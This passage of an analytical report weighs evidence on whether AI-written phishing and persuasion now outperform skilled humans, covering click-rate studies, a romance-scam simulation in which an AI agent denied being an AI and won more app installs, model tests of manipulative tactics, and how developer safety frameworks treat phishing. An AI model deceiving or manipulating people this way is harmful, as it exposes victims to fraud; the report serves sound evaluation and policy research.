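If 21 people wrote 100 emails each, and the correlation between emails by the same author were only 0.01, the human emails would provide about half as much information as 2,100 independent emails.

The comparison with the best human attackers is the hardest to make precisely because their emails take far longer to write. IBM's professionals typically need 16 hours per email, so writing 2,100 would take them about 17 working years. A red team could instead write 50 emails in 800 hours, each for a group of 40 people, while AI wrote 150 for groups of the same size. With ρ at 0.09, the interval around a true tie would then run from about 0.72 to 1.38, which is too wide to confirm a lead as small as Hoxhunt's 24%.

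Consent is difficult because people who know exactly what is coming won't behave normally. In Braunschweig, the university's administration and its elected staff council approved the exercise, and employees could not opt out. The council required clicks to be counted anonymously so that no employer could punish someone for clicking, but this meant participants could not withdraw their data later. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four.

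Researchers who resend old messages have to track who has already seen them, so fully anonymous counts are not enough. UC San Diego Health gave each employee a random identifier, which let the researchers follow people for eight months without learning their names. The hospital also assured staff that their results would not affect their employment.

McKerchar objects to phishing simulations that exploit financial hardship or fears about job security, or that use personal information scraped from social media, because they damage employees' trust. A responsible study would therefore measure parity only for the kinds of phishing an employer can reasonably send to its own staff. AI could compare differently with people on crueller lures, which criminals can still use.

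## How fast the lead changes hands and how well it can be forecast

Without a tracking study of that kind, a forecaster has little data beyond Hoxhunt's three rounds. A simple test is still possible with these: forecast the third round from the first two and measure the error.

### A line through two points

Hoxhunt's log ratio was −0.37 in March 2023 and −0.09 in November 2024, 20 months later. A straight line through these points rises by

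(0.37 − 0.09) / 20 = 0.014 per month

At that pace, the ratio would reach parity in another six and a half months, around June 2025. For March 2025, the line gives −0.09 + 4 × 0.014 = −0.03, or a ratio of 0.97. Hoxhunt measured 1.24, which the line would not have reached until September 2026. Assuming no change since November would have given a forecast of 0.91, which is only slightly further off.

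The line predicts the click rates less accurately than it predicts their ratio. Both rates fell between the first two rounds, so extending the trend gives further falls, to 1.97% for AI and 2.04% for the red teams. The red teams' actual rate was 2.25%, but AI's rose to 2.78%. The ratio forecast looks tolerable only because the ratio doesn't show that AI's rate moved in the opposite direction from its forecast.

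Two points can't reveal such a problem, because a straight line always fits them perfectly and leaves no errors from which to judge its reliability. Hoxhunt also changed its method from a single prompt to an agent between the two points, so the slope partly reflects how long it took to build the agent. If it had built the same agent a year earlier, the line would have been much steeper, even with the same underlying technology.

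Rounding in the published rates can shift the forecast crossing by nine months. November's rounded rates of 2.1% and 2.3% are consistent with ratios from 0.87, which puts the crossing in November 2025, to 0.96, which puts it in February 2025.

Even with the third point, the forecast still depends on which rounds the line is drawn through. The best-fitting line through all three rounds gives a ratio of 1.4 for March 2026. A line from the first round to the last gives 1.7, and a line through the last two gives 3.1. The last two rounds are the most comparable, since both tested the agent, but they are only four months apart, so one good month for AI's lures would make that line much steeper. Hoxhunt hasn't published a later click rate to check these forecasts against.

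### What a forecaster could have said

A careful forecaster in November 2024 would have given a range, and the simplest one allows only for random variation in which recipients clicked. If Hoxhunt had sent equal numbers of AI and human emails in every round, the 95% range for March 2025 would have been 0.87 to 1.08, and the chance of a result of 1.24 would have been less than one in 100,000.

That range is far too narrow because it leaves out chance differences in which emails each side sent. If the red teams used a dozen emails in each of the later rounds, and these varied in click rate as much as the ten in the San Diego hospital experiment, the range would widen to roughly 0.5 to 2.0. AI would then have a 46% chance of leading in March 2025, and about a one in four chance of leading by 24% or more.

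The figure of a dozen human emails is a guess, since Hoxhunt hasn't published the number. But with any small number, the sensible forecast was that either side might well be ahead in the next round and that a 25% lead would be unremarkable. A forecaster could have said this without knowing anything about the next generation of models, but could not have named the month of the crossing.

### Forecasts that people made

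Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, three of the researchers behind the Harvard-led experiments, made the most direct prediction. In *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (May 2024), they wrote that they expected language models "to surpass human capability within the coming years". Ten months later, Hoxhunt reported that AI had done so. In Braunschweig, however, AI's click rate was less than half the human rate. Both results are compatible with the prediction because it specifies no year, type of phishing or standard of human writer.

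The article also made AI's starting position look better than it was. It reported that 60% of people fell for "AI-automated phishing" and called this comparable to the rate for emails written by human experts. Further down, it gave rates of 37% for GPT-4's emails, 62% for GPT-4's emails after human experts had checked them, and 74% for the experts' own, which are the midpoints of the two sets of rates from the 2023 experiment. The 60% therefore refers to the emails that experts had checked, and the automated ones had a parity ratio of 0.5 (37% against 74%).

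Heiding and colleagues predicted cost more accurately. They expected automation to make personalised phishing as cheap as mass phishing, and in Braunschweig a personalised email cost three cents.

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that over the next two years AI would "almost certainly" make social engineering (manipulating people for an attacker's benefit) more effective, more efficient and harder to detect. On the British government's scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%.

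The prediction about efficiency came true. Whether AI made phishing more effective depends on what the attacker would have done without it. In Braunschweig, personalised emails written by AI did better than generic phishing but worse than an expert's emails. The NCSC had forecast something similar, with "significant uplift" for unskilled criminals and hacktivists and a smaller gain for states and organised crime. This fits the pattern that AI beats hurried or inexperienced writers more easily than good ones, but none of the phishing experiments measured how much AI helps novices.

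Another of NCSC's forecasts is harder to score because it didn't define "difficult". It wrote that by 2025 AI would make it difficult for everyone, whatever their knowledge of security, to tell whether an email was genuine. About 90% of the people who received AI spear phishing in Braunschweig didn't click, but some of them may have thought the email was genuine and ignored it because the conference didn't interest them.

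In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for social engineering, as forecast earlier. It expected the biggest new development to come from finding and exploiting flaws in software. It also considered fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027, but that forecast concerns whole intrusions, and the Harvard-led team had already automated the research and writing of spear phishing in 2024. NCSC added that "technical surprise is likely", which is sound advice but hard to prove wrong.

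When Hoxhunt announced the crossing in April 2025, it was confident that the trend in AI's effectiveness would accelerate, and it expected criminal phishing services to adopt AI agents "soon". A larger lead in the next round would have supported the first forecast, but the click rates for 2026 are missing, so it remains unresolved.

### A forecasting question that nobody could answer

Surveys and forecasting sites are useful because they ask for a number and a deadline. At the end of 2024, several of them asked whether OpenAI would rate one of its models a "High" persuasion risk, before any safeguards were applied, by the end of 2025. OpenAI's highest rating at the time was "Medium".

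Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, whose median answer was 40%. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) stood at 52% with 11 forecasters. A second version of the question, open for eight days in February 2025, ended at 41% with ten forecasters.

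Nobody can score these answers, because OpenAI stopped rating persuasion as a risk in April 2025, as Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explained to the survey's respondents in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. The question was in any case a poor substitute for one about phishing. It asked how a company would classify its own product, and a model can be good at changing opinions without being good at impersonating a payroll department.

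The same survey had three similar questions that did get answers, about OpenAI's ratings for other risks. The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score,

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, about the same as saying 50% every time. The last answer is debatable, since Binksmith and colleagues expected in May 2025 that OpenAI's new system would make that question unanswerable too. Without it the average is 0.14.

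The same people were much better at forecasting test scores. They expected the best model to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they forecast 62% and the best model reached 82%.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. This problem is worse for phishing. FrontierMath has fixed problems and many dated scores, whereas a phishing forecaster has three ratios from one company and some scattered tests with different writers and readers. None of the forecasts above gave a probability that AI would beat a specified group of people in a specified phishing test. A forecast of that kind could have been scored in March 2025.

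### Contests in live persuasion

Persuasion in conversation is a related skill with a clearer record, but it differs from phishing. Someone who argues for a tax policy or asks for a donation wants the listener to agree to a real request, while a phisher needs the recipient to believe something false about who is writing or where a link leads. An AI system could therefore be excellent at persuasion and mediocre at phishing.

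Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, review earlier persuasion contests between AI and people. The first AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and those that faced professional debaters were less persuasive than their opponents. In 2024 and 2025, AI matched or beat members of the public recruited online, including people who were paid extra for succeeding. Hackenburg's team, from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, then looked for people who could still out-persuade AI.

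In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved participants' ratings by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, compared with about 13 points for AI.

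Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, also lost to AI, by 5.9 points. In a final experiment, canvassers and AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

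Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people, some of them twice, across their first two experiments, and none had an estimate above AI's. AI's lead therefore can't come from one weak writer or one badly chosen email, as it could in most of the phishing tests. This is much stronger evidence of a crossing than any phishing study offers.

The reason for AI's lead matters for phishing. AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

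A phishing email is closer to the restricted version because it is one short message, and the sender usually gets no chance to answer doubts with more facts. The near tie in that condition is consistent with the US university's matched retest. In phishing, AI's greater output helps mainly by letting an attacker write to more people, which is also how SNAP_R won on Twitter in 2016.

In these experiments, some models made more false claims than the human persuaders did, and others made fewer. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up. But neither side had to pass off a dangerous link as harmless, as a phisher does.

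AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. That would limit a political campaign much more than a phisher, who needs to convince the victim for only a minute.

### A week-long friendship with a false partner

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers, who believed they were getting to know two people online. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent that denied being an AI and was built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

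After seven days of platonic chat on WhatsApp, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the humans', or about ten and four people respectively. They also reported trusting the AI partner more and sent it most of their messages.

A ratio of 2.5 is larger than almost any in the phishing studies, but it rests on a difference of six people. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the statistical significance of that difference depends on how many complied with both. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the difference is significant (p = 0.03). If only three did, it is not (p = 0.07), and if none did, p rises to 0.18. The evidence for a difference in trust ratings is stronger (p = 0.007).

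The requests also differed, with the human partners recommending a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some volunteers may simply have preferred one app. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these staff lacked a real scammer's desperation and months of practice. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out before the end.

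Interviews with people inside scam compounds, the guarded sites where many trafficked workers run these schemes, show that a human baseline without AI would be hard to find. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to translate, polish and draft replies. They also said that cost was holding back full automation of the conversations, because forced labour was still cheaper than access to the models. AI had reached cost parity for a single personalised email years earlier, but a conversation lasting weeks takes far more text, and the workers AI would replace earn almost nothing.

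AI's lead over people was 24% at best in Hoxhunt's emails, about 55% over debaters in a 14-minute conversation, and 150% in a week of chat. AI may gain as the exchange gets longer, and the experiment with restricted replies gives a reason why it might, but this is only a hypothesis because the human opponents also differed, from elite red teams to university staff with two days of training. Testing it would require one group of writers to compete with the same AI system at all three lengths.

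### Why the lead can flip between two tests

The lead can change hands suddenly, partly because a small change is enough to reverse it when the two sides are close. Between November 2024 and March 2025, AI's click rate at Hoxhunt rose by about seven clicks per thousand emails. That moved AI from behind people to ahead of them, which Hoxhunt called AI's "Skynet Moment", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

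Abilities also improve in steps, because developers release models on particular days and an attacker with a working system can swap in a new model almost at once. The effect can be large when each stage of the system depends on the one before, as in the four-stage Braunschweig system. Raising the success rate of every stage from 80% to 95% would nearly double the share of correct emails, from 41% to 81%.

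Czybik and colleagues saw how abruptly performance can improve with model size when they were choosing a model to pick a suitable sender for each email. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on 100 profiles. The model with one billion parameters made a usable choice 9% of the time, the one with four billion 92%, and the one with 12 billion 99%. An attacker whose computer could run only the smallest model would have concluded that the method didn't work, but with a slightly better computer would have concluded that it did.

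Changes to the software around a model can matter as much as a new model. In the persuasion experiments, limits on length and speed shifted the result by about four points with no change to the models' training. Hoxhunt's gain could also have come from better prompts. A crossing is therefore hard to forecast from model release dates alone, because an agent improved in private can overtake people at any time.

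### What could reverse a crossing

AI could also lose a lead gained this way if readers got better at resisting its messages in particular. Osterman Research suggested, for example, that readers might come to treat near-perfect prose as a warning sign.

Research on persuasion suggests that recognising a message as AI-written may not do much to help people resist it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Phishing might be different when the email imitates a colleague known for blunt, misspelt emails, but probably not when it imitates a human resources department that already uses a chatbot to write its emails.

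Filters could reverse a crossing if they caught more of AI's messages than people's. They would have to look for signs other than harmful wording. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them, since friendly conversation looks harmless. Email filters can also check for signs such as repeated sender names and newly registered web addresses.

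A developer could also make its models refuse to help with phishing, which would lower the results for anyone who relied on them. An attacker running an open model would be unaffected, so AI might fall below human parity in a test of one product and remain above it elsewhere.

People could also improve. Hackenburg's team gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. It would be easier for phishers to use AI themselves, which would bring the parity ratio back towards 1 while making phishing more effective overall.

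### How old the evidence is

By the time a phishing result appears, the model tested has usually been replaced. The table gives the newest model each study used for the phishing it compared or measured, and how long after that model's release the results were first published. It leaves out Hoxhunt's later rounds because the company hasn't named the models in its agent.

| Study | Newest model (release) | Test | First published | Months from release |
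|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovTech | GPT-3 (June 2020) | By August 2021 | August 2021 | 14 |
| Hoxhunt, first round | ChatGPT (November 2022) | Early 2023 | March 2023 | 4 |
| IBM | ChatGPT (November 2022) | 2023 | October 2023 | 11 |
| Harvard-led, 2023 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2023 | August 2023 | 5 |
| US university | GPT-4 (March 2023) | November 2023 | January 2024 | 10 |
| BYU text messages | GPT-4 (March 2023) | From about late 2023 | June 2024 | 15 |
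| Harvard-led, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Second half of 2024 | Late 2024 | About 6 |
| US university retest | GPT-4 (March 2023) | By April 2025 | April 2025 | 25 |
| Three companies | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Spring 2024 | 2025 | At least 22 |
| Braunschweig | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | March 2025 or later | January 2026 | 12 |
| BYU email survey | GPT-4o (May 2024) | By September 2026 | September 2026 | 28 |

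The median is 12 months. Braunschweig's test date is an inference from the team's trials of Gemma 3, which Google released in March 2025.

Hoxhunt's series gives a rough idea of how much the parity ratio could change in a year. It would rise by 18% at the pace of the first two rounds, and to two and a half times its starting value at the pace of the last two. Neither pace is a reliable forecast, but the difference shows that a published ratio may be slightly or badly out of date, and readers can't tell which from the ratio alone.

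Most people also hear of a result after its first publication. BYU's pilot appeared in June 2024 as Francia, Hansen and colleagues' *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, but the news coverage came in September 2026, three and a half years after GPT-4's release. The second Harvard-led experiment was public by the end of 2024, but its journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, came out in an issue dated June 2026. If these studies are sorted by final publication date, AI ties with experts in June 2026 and loses to one in August, when the Braunschweig team presented its paper, but that order doesn't show whether AI was getting better or worse.

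Studies can be done faster. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a fundraising experiment in spring 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February, and published the results in June. They probably saved months by recruiting participants online and not needing an employer to approve deceptive emails to its staff.

None of the phishing tests in the table used a frontier model from 2026. *Engineered Persuasion*, the newest study, used GPT-4o and asked people what they would do. The most recent click test that names the frontier model it used is the Harvard-led experiment of 2024. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was two and a half years old by December 2026. Companies may have newer, unreleased results, and Hoxhunt's claim to have beaten red teams in 2026 could be based on such results.

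BIFOLD expects more powerful models to get higher click rates than the small ones tested in Braunschweig. This forecast can be tested because the researchers published their instructions to the models and the human expert's result. Someone could run the same system with a 2026 model at a similar university, send a new set of human-written emails for comparison, and see whether the AI emails still get less than half as many clicks as the human ones.

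## What a crossing means for dangerous-capability thresholds

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model acquires them. A dangerous-capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. If companies leave phishing out of their frameworks, laws based on them may not cover it either.

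### Experts, uplift and harm

Developers can set a threshold by comparing a model with human experts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, does this for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of a few hundred specialists. A model can reach the policy's threshold for automated research by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.

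An uplift threshold compares an attacker who has the model with the same attacker without it. For chemical and biological weapons that already exist, Anthropic asks whether a model would significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model can meet this threshold without matching an expert if it gets novices much further than they would get alone.

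A threshold based on expected harm also accounts for how much damage the uplift would do and how likely that damage is. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets its cyber threshold at enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends a similar approach, in which developers map the paths from a model to a severe outcome.

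The Braunschweig system shows how these approaches can disagree. Its emails fell far short of a human expert's, but they drew 1.8 times as many clicks as generic phishing sent to comparable people. That is a real uplift for a criminal who would otherwise have sent generic phishing. How much harm it would do depends on what happens before and after the click.

### From a click to a loss

The expected harm from a phishing campaign is

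harm = messages sent × share delivered × click rate × share of clicks that lead to a loss × average loss

Parity in click rate makes only the third term equal. Suppose a criminal spends 40 hours a week on spear phishing, every email arrives, and the click rates are those from Braunschweig. Writing each email by hand takes seven minutes. With AI, the criminal spends one minute supervising each email, as the Harvard-led team assumed in its profit estimates.

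| | By hand | AI at its measured click rate | AI at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 343 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Clicks | 83 | 249 | 582 |
| Clicks compared with working by hand | 1 | 3 | 7 |

AI gets three times as many clicks even though each email is less than half as effective. At parity, it would get seven times as many, but the harm increases steadily with the parity ratio and doesn't jump when the ratio reaches 1. In this example, the criminal gains from switching to AI once the ratio passes one-seventh, or about 0.14.

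The last two terms could matter more than the click rate, but none of the tests measured them separately for AI and human phishing. In Heiding and colleagues' profit estimates, the share of clicks that lead to a loss could vary thirteenfold, and the average haul was only $136. But the Anti-Phishing Working Group's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) found that criminals who impersonated a colleague or supplier by email to get a wire transfer asked for $61,732 on average, up 45% from the previous quarter. Many of these requests must have failed, so the figure isn't an average loss. Still, the 45% rise in one quarter is larger than the 24% by which Hoxhunt's AI outperformed its red teams.

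Most of the click tests also don't measure whether messages get past email filters. If a filter stopped half of the AI's messages and none of the human ones, a parity ratio of 1 among delivered messages would fall to 0.5 among all messages sent.

The formula gives total harm, but Google DeepMind's thresholds concern additional harm. A gang might switch from copying its mass emails from a template to writing them with AI. If the new emails worked no better and the gang sent no more of them, AI's share of its phishing would go from zero to 100% with no additional harm.

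### Where phishing fits in the frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, introduced in late 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, each graded from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), tracks three areas of capability and no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

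Phishing would have trouble qualifying under OpenAI's updated risk framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Phishing is plausible and easy to measure, but it is an old crime, so it would be hard to call novel however well AI did it.

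Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of risks for further research. He also argued that a company can't just defend itself against the dangers it can describe in detail. That argument is stronger for persuasion in general than for phishing, whose dangers are easy to describe.

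By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and version 3.1 keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" while interacting with people in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

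A phishing email fits that definition badly because the recipient usually reads one message and never has a conversation with the model, whereas a week-long romance scam run by a chatbot would fit it well.

Phishing could also count as a cyber risk. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind divided more than ten major cyberattacks into seven stages and asked experts what each stage cost and how much of it AI could automate. One stage is delivery, which attackers often achieve by phishing. This approach would detect a fall in the cost of phishing even if AI's click rate stayed below the human rate. But the company's cyber tests cover reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden, none of which involves persuading anyone. So neither the conversation tests nor the technical attack tests cover phishing.

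Anthropic's policy has no threshold for phishing, persuasion or cyberattacks. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and a separate usage policy covers other harms. Phishing is very costly in total, and APWG cites more than $3 billion in reported US losses in 2025 from scams that impersonate colleagues and suppliers. But no single phishing campaign comes near the level of harm the policy covers.

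Harmful manipulation is more firmly established as a risk in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a sample company policy that draws on the code and lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The code leaves companies to define the level at which each risk becomes unacceptable, so they can choose human parity but don't have to.

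None of these frameworks makes human parity at phishing, persuasion or manipulation a trigger. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do compare models with humans in their thresholds for AI research, but both comparisons include cost, which a click rate doesn't measure. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it can fully automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams for about the same total cost.

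### Tests on people and on simulated victims

Google DeepMind tests manipulation on people. For the Gemini 3 Pro report, it recruited 610 volunteers online. Some talked to a chatbot with instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative tactics it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The company compared how far each group's opinions moved and how willing its members were to donate money or sign a petition.

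Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the flashcards on most measures. Google DeepMind found no significant difference between the two models and concluded that both were well below the level that would prompt a closer look. Comparing a model with flashcards is a reasonable way to measure uplift, because it shows what a chatbot adds to written arguments. Testing whether the model is better than a skilled human manipulator would require a comparison with one.

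The company has since published a larger set of nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises them. Success in one area didn't predict success in another, and AI was least effective on health topics. Results that don't carry over from investments to food supplements are unlikely to show how well a model can impersonate an IT department. King also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

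Other developers replace the person with another AI system. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results for MakeMeSay, a game in which the model tries to get its opponent to say a secret codeword. The model has 15 turns, can't use the word itself and loses if the opponent guesses it. The opponent was a version of the smaller Grok 3 Mini without reasoning. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for the older Grok 4.

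xAI notes that the game is particularly simple, and takes Grok 4.20's low score as a sign that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. This is reassuring only if a model that could manipulate people would also do well at the game, and xAI offers no evidence that it would. The system card gives human scores for six biology and chemistry tests but none for MakeMeSay, so it can't show how the model compares with a person.

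Simulated victims do have the advantage that a fixed model's susceptibility to phishing doesn't change from year to year, so the model could serve as a constant measure while people change. Researchers would first have to show that the same messages work on the model as on people. They could give it the emails from earlier field tests and check whether those with the highest click rates also get clicks from the model.

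Developers also test whether a model is willing to deceive people, not only whether it can. Google DeepMind had an AI system play the user and counted the manipulative tactics in the conversations. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the tests on people gave no sign that it was more effective. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models had become less willing to argue for harmful causes, while Gemini had become more willing.

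Willingness matters for phishing because a capable model can refuse to help. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model handles requests to help with fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. On a public test of explicitly malicious tasks, including fraud and cybercrime, Grok 4.20 broke xAI's rules 30% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in the persuasion contests by Hackenburg and colleagues, which did have AI compete against skilled people. But no one was sent a phishing message in those contests or in the developers' tests described here.

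### What criminals were sending

Hoxhunt's AI overtook its red teams in March 2025, but the company saw little AI in real attacks for most of that year. Baker and Cartier report signs of AI in fewer than 5% of user-reported phishing emails in each of the first 11 months, then in 56% of those sampled from December and 40% of those sampled from January 2026.

The December emails were mostly polished mass templates, such as fake offers, bank messages and invoices, whereas Hoxhunt's agent had reportedly beaten people with emails written for particular users. Attackers have long sent mass templates like these, and Baker and Cartier describe the December emails as better-looking versions of familiar ones. A forecaster who took the crossing as a warning of automated spear phishing would have been wrong about what came next, at least in the attacks that Hoxhunt could see.

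Hoxhunt looked for surface signs of AI, such as emojis beside the main request, rounded buttons, formal language, and tidy labels in the email's underlying code. A person who writes neat code could be mistaken for AI. More importantly, a short plain-text email that seems to come from a colleague might show none of these signs even if AI wrote it. The method is therefore most likely to miss the personal emails that matter most for judging parity.

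Baker and Cartier don't give their sample sizes, and November's sample was smaller than the other two, although its 4% was in line with earlier months. The jump from 4% to 56% in one month may have come from a few large campaigns or one popular phishing kit adopting AI-made templates, rather than from most criminals changing their methods. The samples also include only emails that got past the filters and that somebody reported, so they leave out any that deceived everyone who read them.

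Baker and Cartier also conclude that AI hasn't mastered personalisation, because many emails still contained unfilled placeholders where the target's details should have been. But ordinary mailing software fills in placeholders, so these errors show that some criminals use that software carelessly. They are weak evidence of how well a language model could write to a particular person.

Independent figures are hard to find. SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026) takes the same percentages from Hoxhunt. APWG collects its own data on phishing as a whole but doesn't estimate how much of it uses AI. It counted 1,069,681 phishing sites in the second quarter of 2026, 10.1% more than in the first. The 425,808 in June were the most in any month since April 2023, when there were 597,789.

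The total in June 2026 was thus still well below the total in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Counting sites doesn't show how many emails led to each one or how many people they fooled, so criminals may have become more productive in ways APWG can't see. But there is no sign of the large increase in volume that one might have expected from cheap AI writing.

APWG's count of distinct email campaigns fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, even though that period includes Hoxhunt's surge. The count later recovered to 83,951. Some of the fall may not be real, because email systems sometimes stop people from forwarding phishing messages to APWG.

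A sudden rise in attacks also doesn't have to come from AI. According to the security company Fortra, attempts to obtain wire transfers by impersonation rose 88% in the second quarter of 2026. Fortra attributes much of the increase to a single gang that sends fake invoices for executive coaching.

### The case for parity as a trigger

Anyone can understand what it means for AI to fool more people than a professional does. Researchers can also measure this before anyone gets hurt, because a phishing simulation records clicks without stealing anything. A threshold based on expected harm would need the last two terms of the formula, and good data on those may be available only after thefts have happened, if at all.

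Outsiders can also check a parity result. Several universities have run phishing tests, but they can't inspect a company's internal estimate of expected harm. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the newsletter frontierrisk, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The result of a public parity test would be harder for a company to dismiss.

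Developers already accept comparisons with experts for weapons and AI research. They can consistently leave them out for phishing because many people can write a good phishing email, while expertise in new biological weapons is scarce. If only a few hundred people have that expertise and almost none of them would help a terrorist, a model that can replace one of them removes a real obstacle. Criminals already employ people who write good phishing emails, so a model that equals those people gives criminals something they could already get. Its added risk depends on how much cheaper it is and how many more victims it lets them reach.

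This is the strongest argument against a parity trigger, and the Braunschweig result supports it. AI's click rate was less than half the human expert's, but each click already cost far less. A trigger set at parity would not have fired despite that drop in cost.

The result also depends on the human baseline, which a developer could choose to get the result it wants. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could hire a better red team or give it more time, while one that wanted to advertise its model could test it against students. An outside body could prevent this by fixing the baseline in advance. Phishing studies also take about a year to appear, so a new model might cross the threshold long before anyone published the evidence.

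Finally, a developer can restrict only its own models, and attackers can switch to open ones like those used in Braunschweig. Google DeepMind's framework allows for this. When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it can consider whether other companies' models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards.

An uplift test would be more useful than a parity test. Researchers could randomly assign novices a new commercial model, an open model or no AI, and count the clicks each group obtained per hour of work. The difference between the first two groups would show what the commercial model adds to what criminals can already get. A randomised biology trial cited by Google DeepMind made a similar comparison between novices with help from language models and novices with only the internet. A phishing version would need many messages from each group and an employer willing to receive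 them, so it would be no easier to run than a good parity test.

### How early a warning would have to come

Developers try to act before a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its main ones to warn that a model might reach a main threshold before the next assessment. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly places "yellow lines" below its "red lines", and the risks it covers include persuasion and manipulation.

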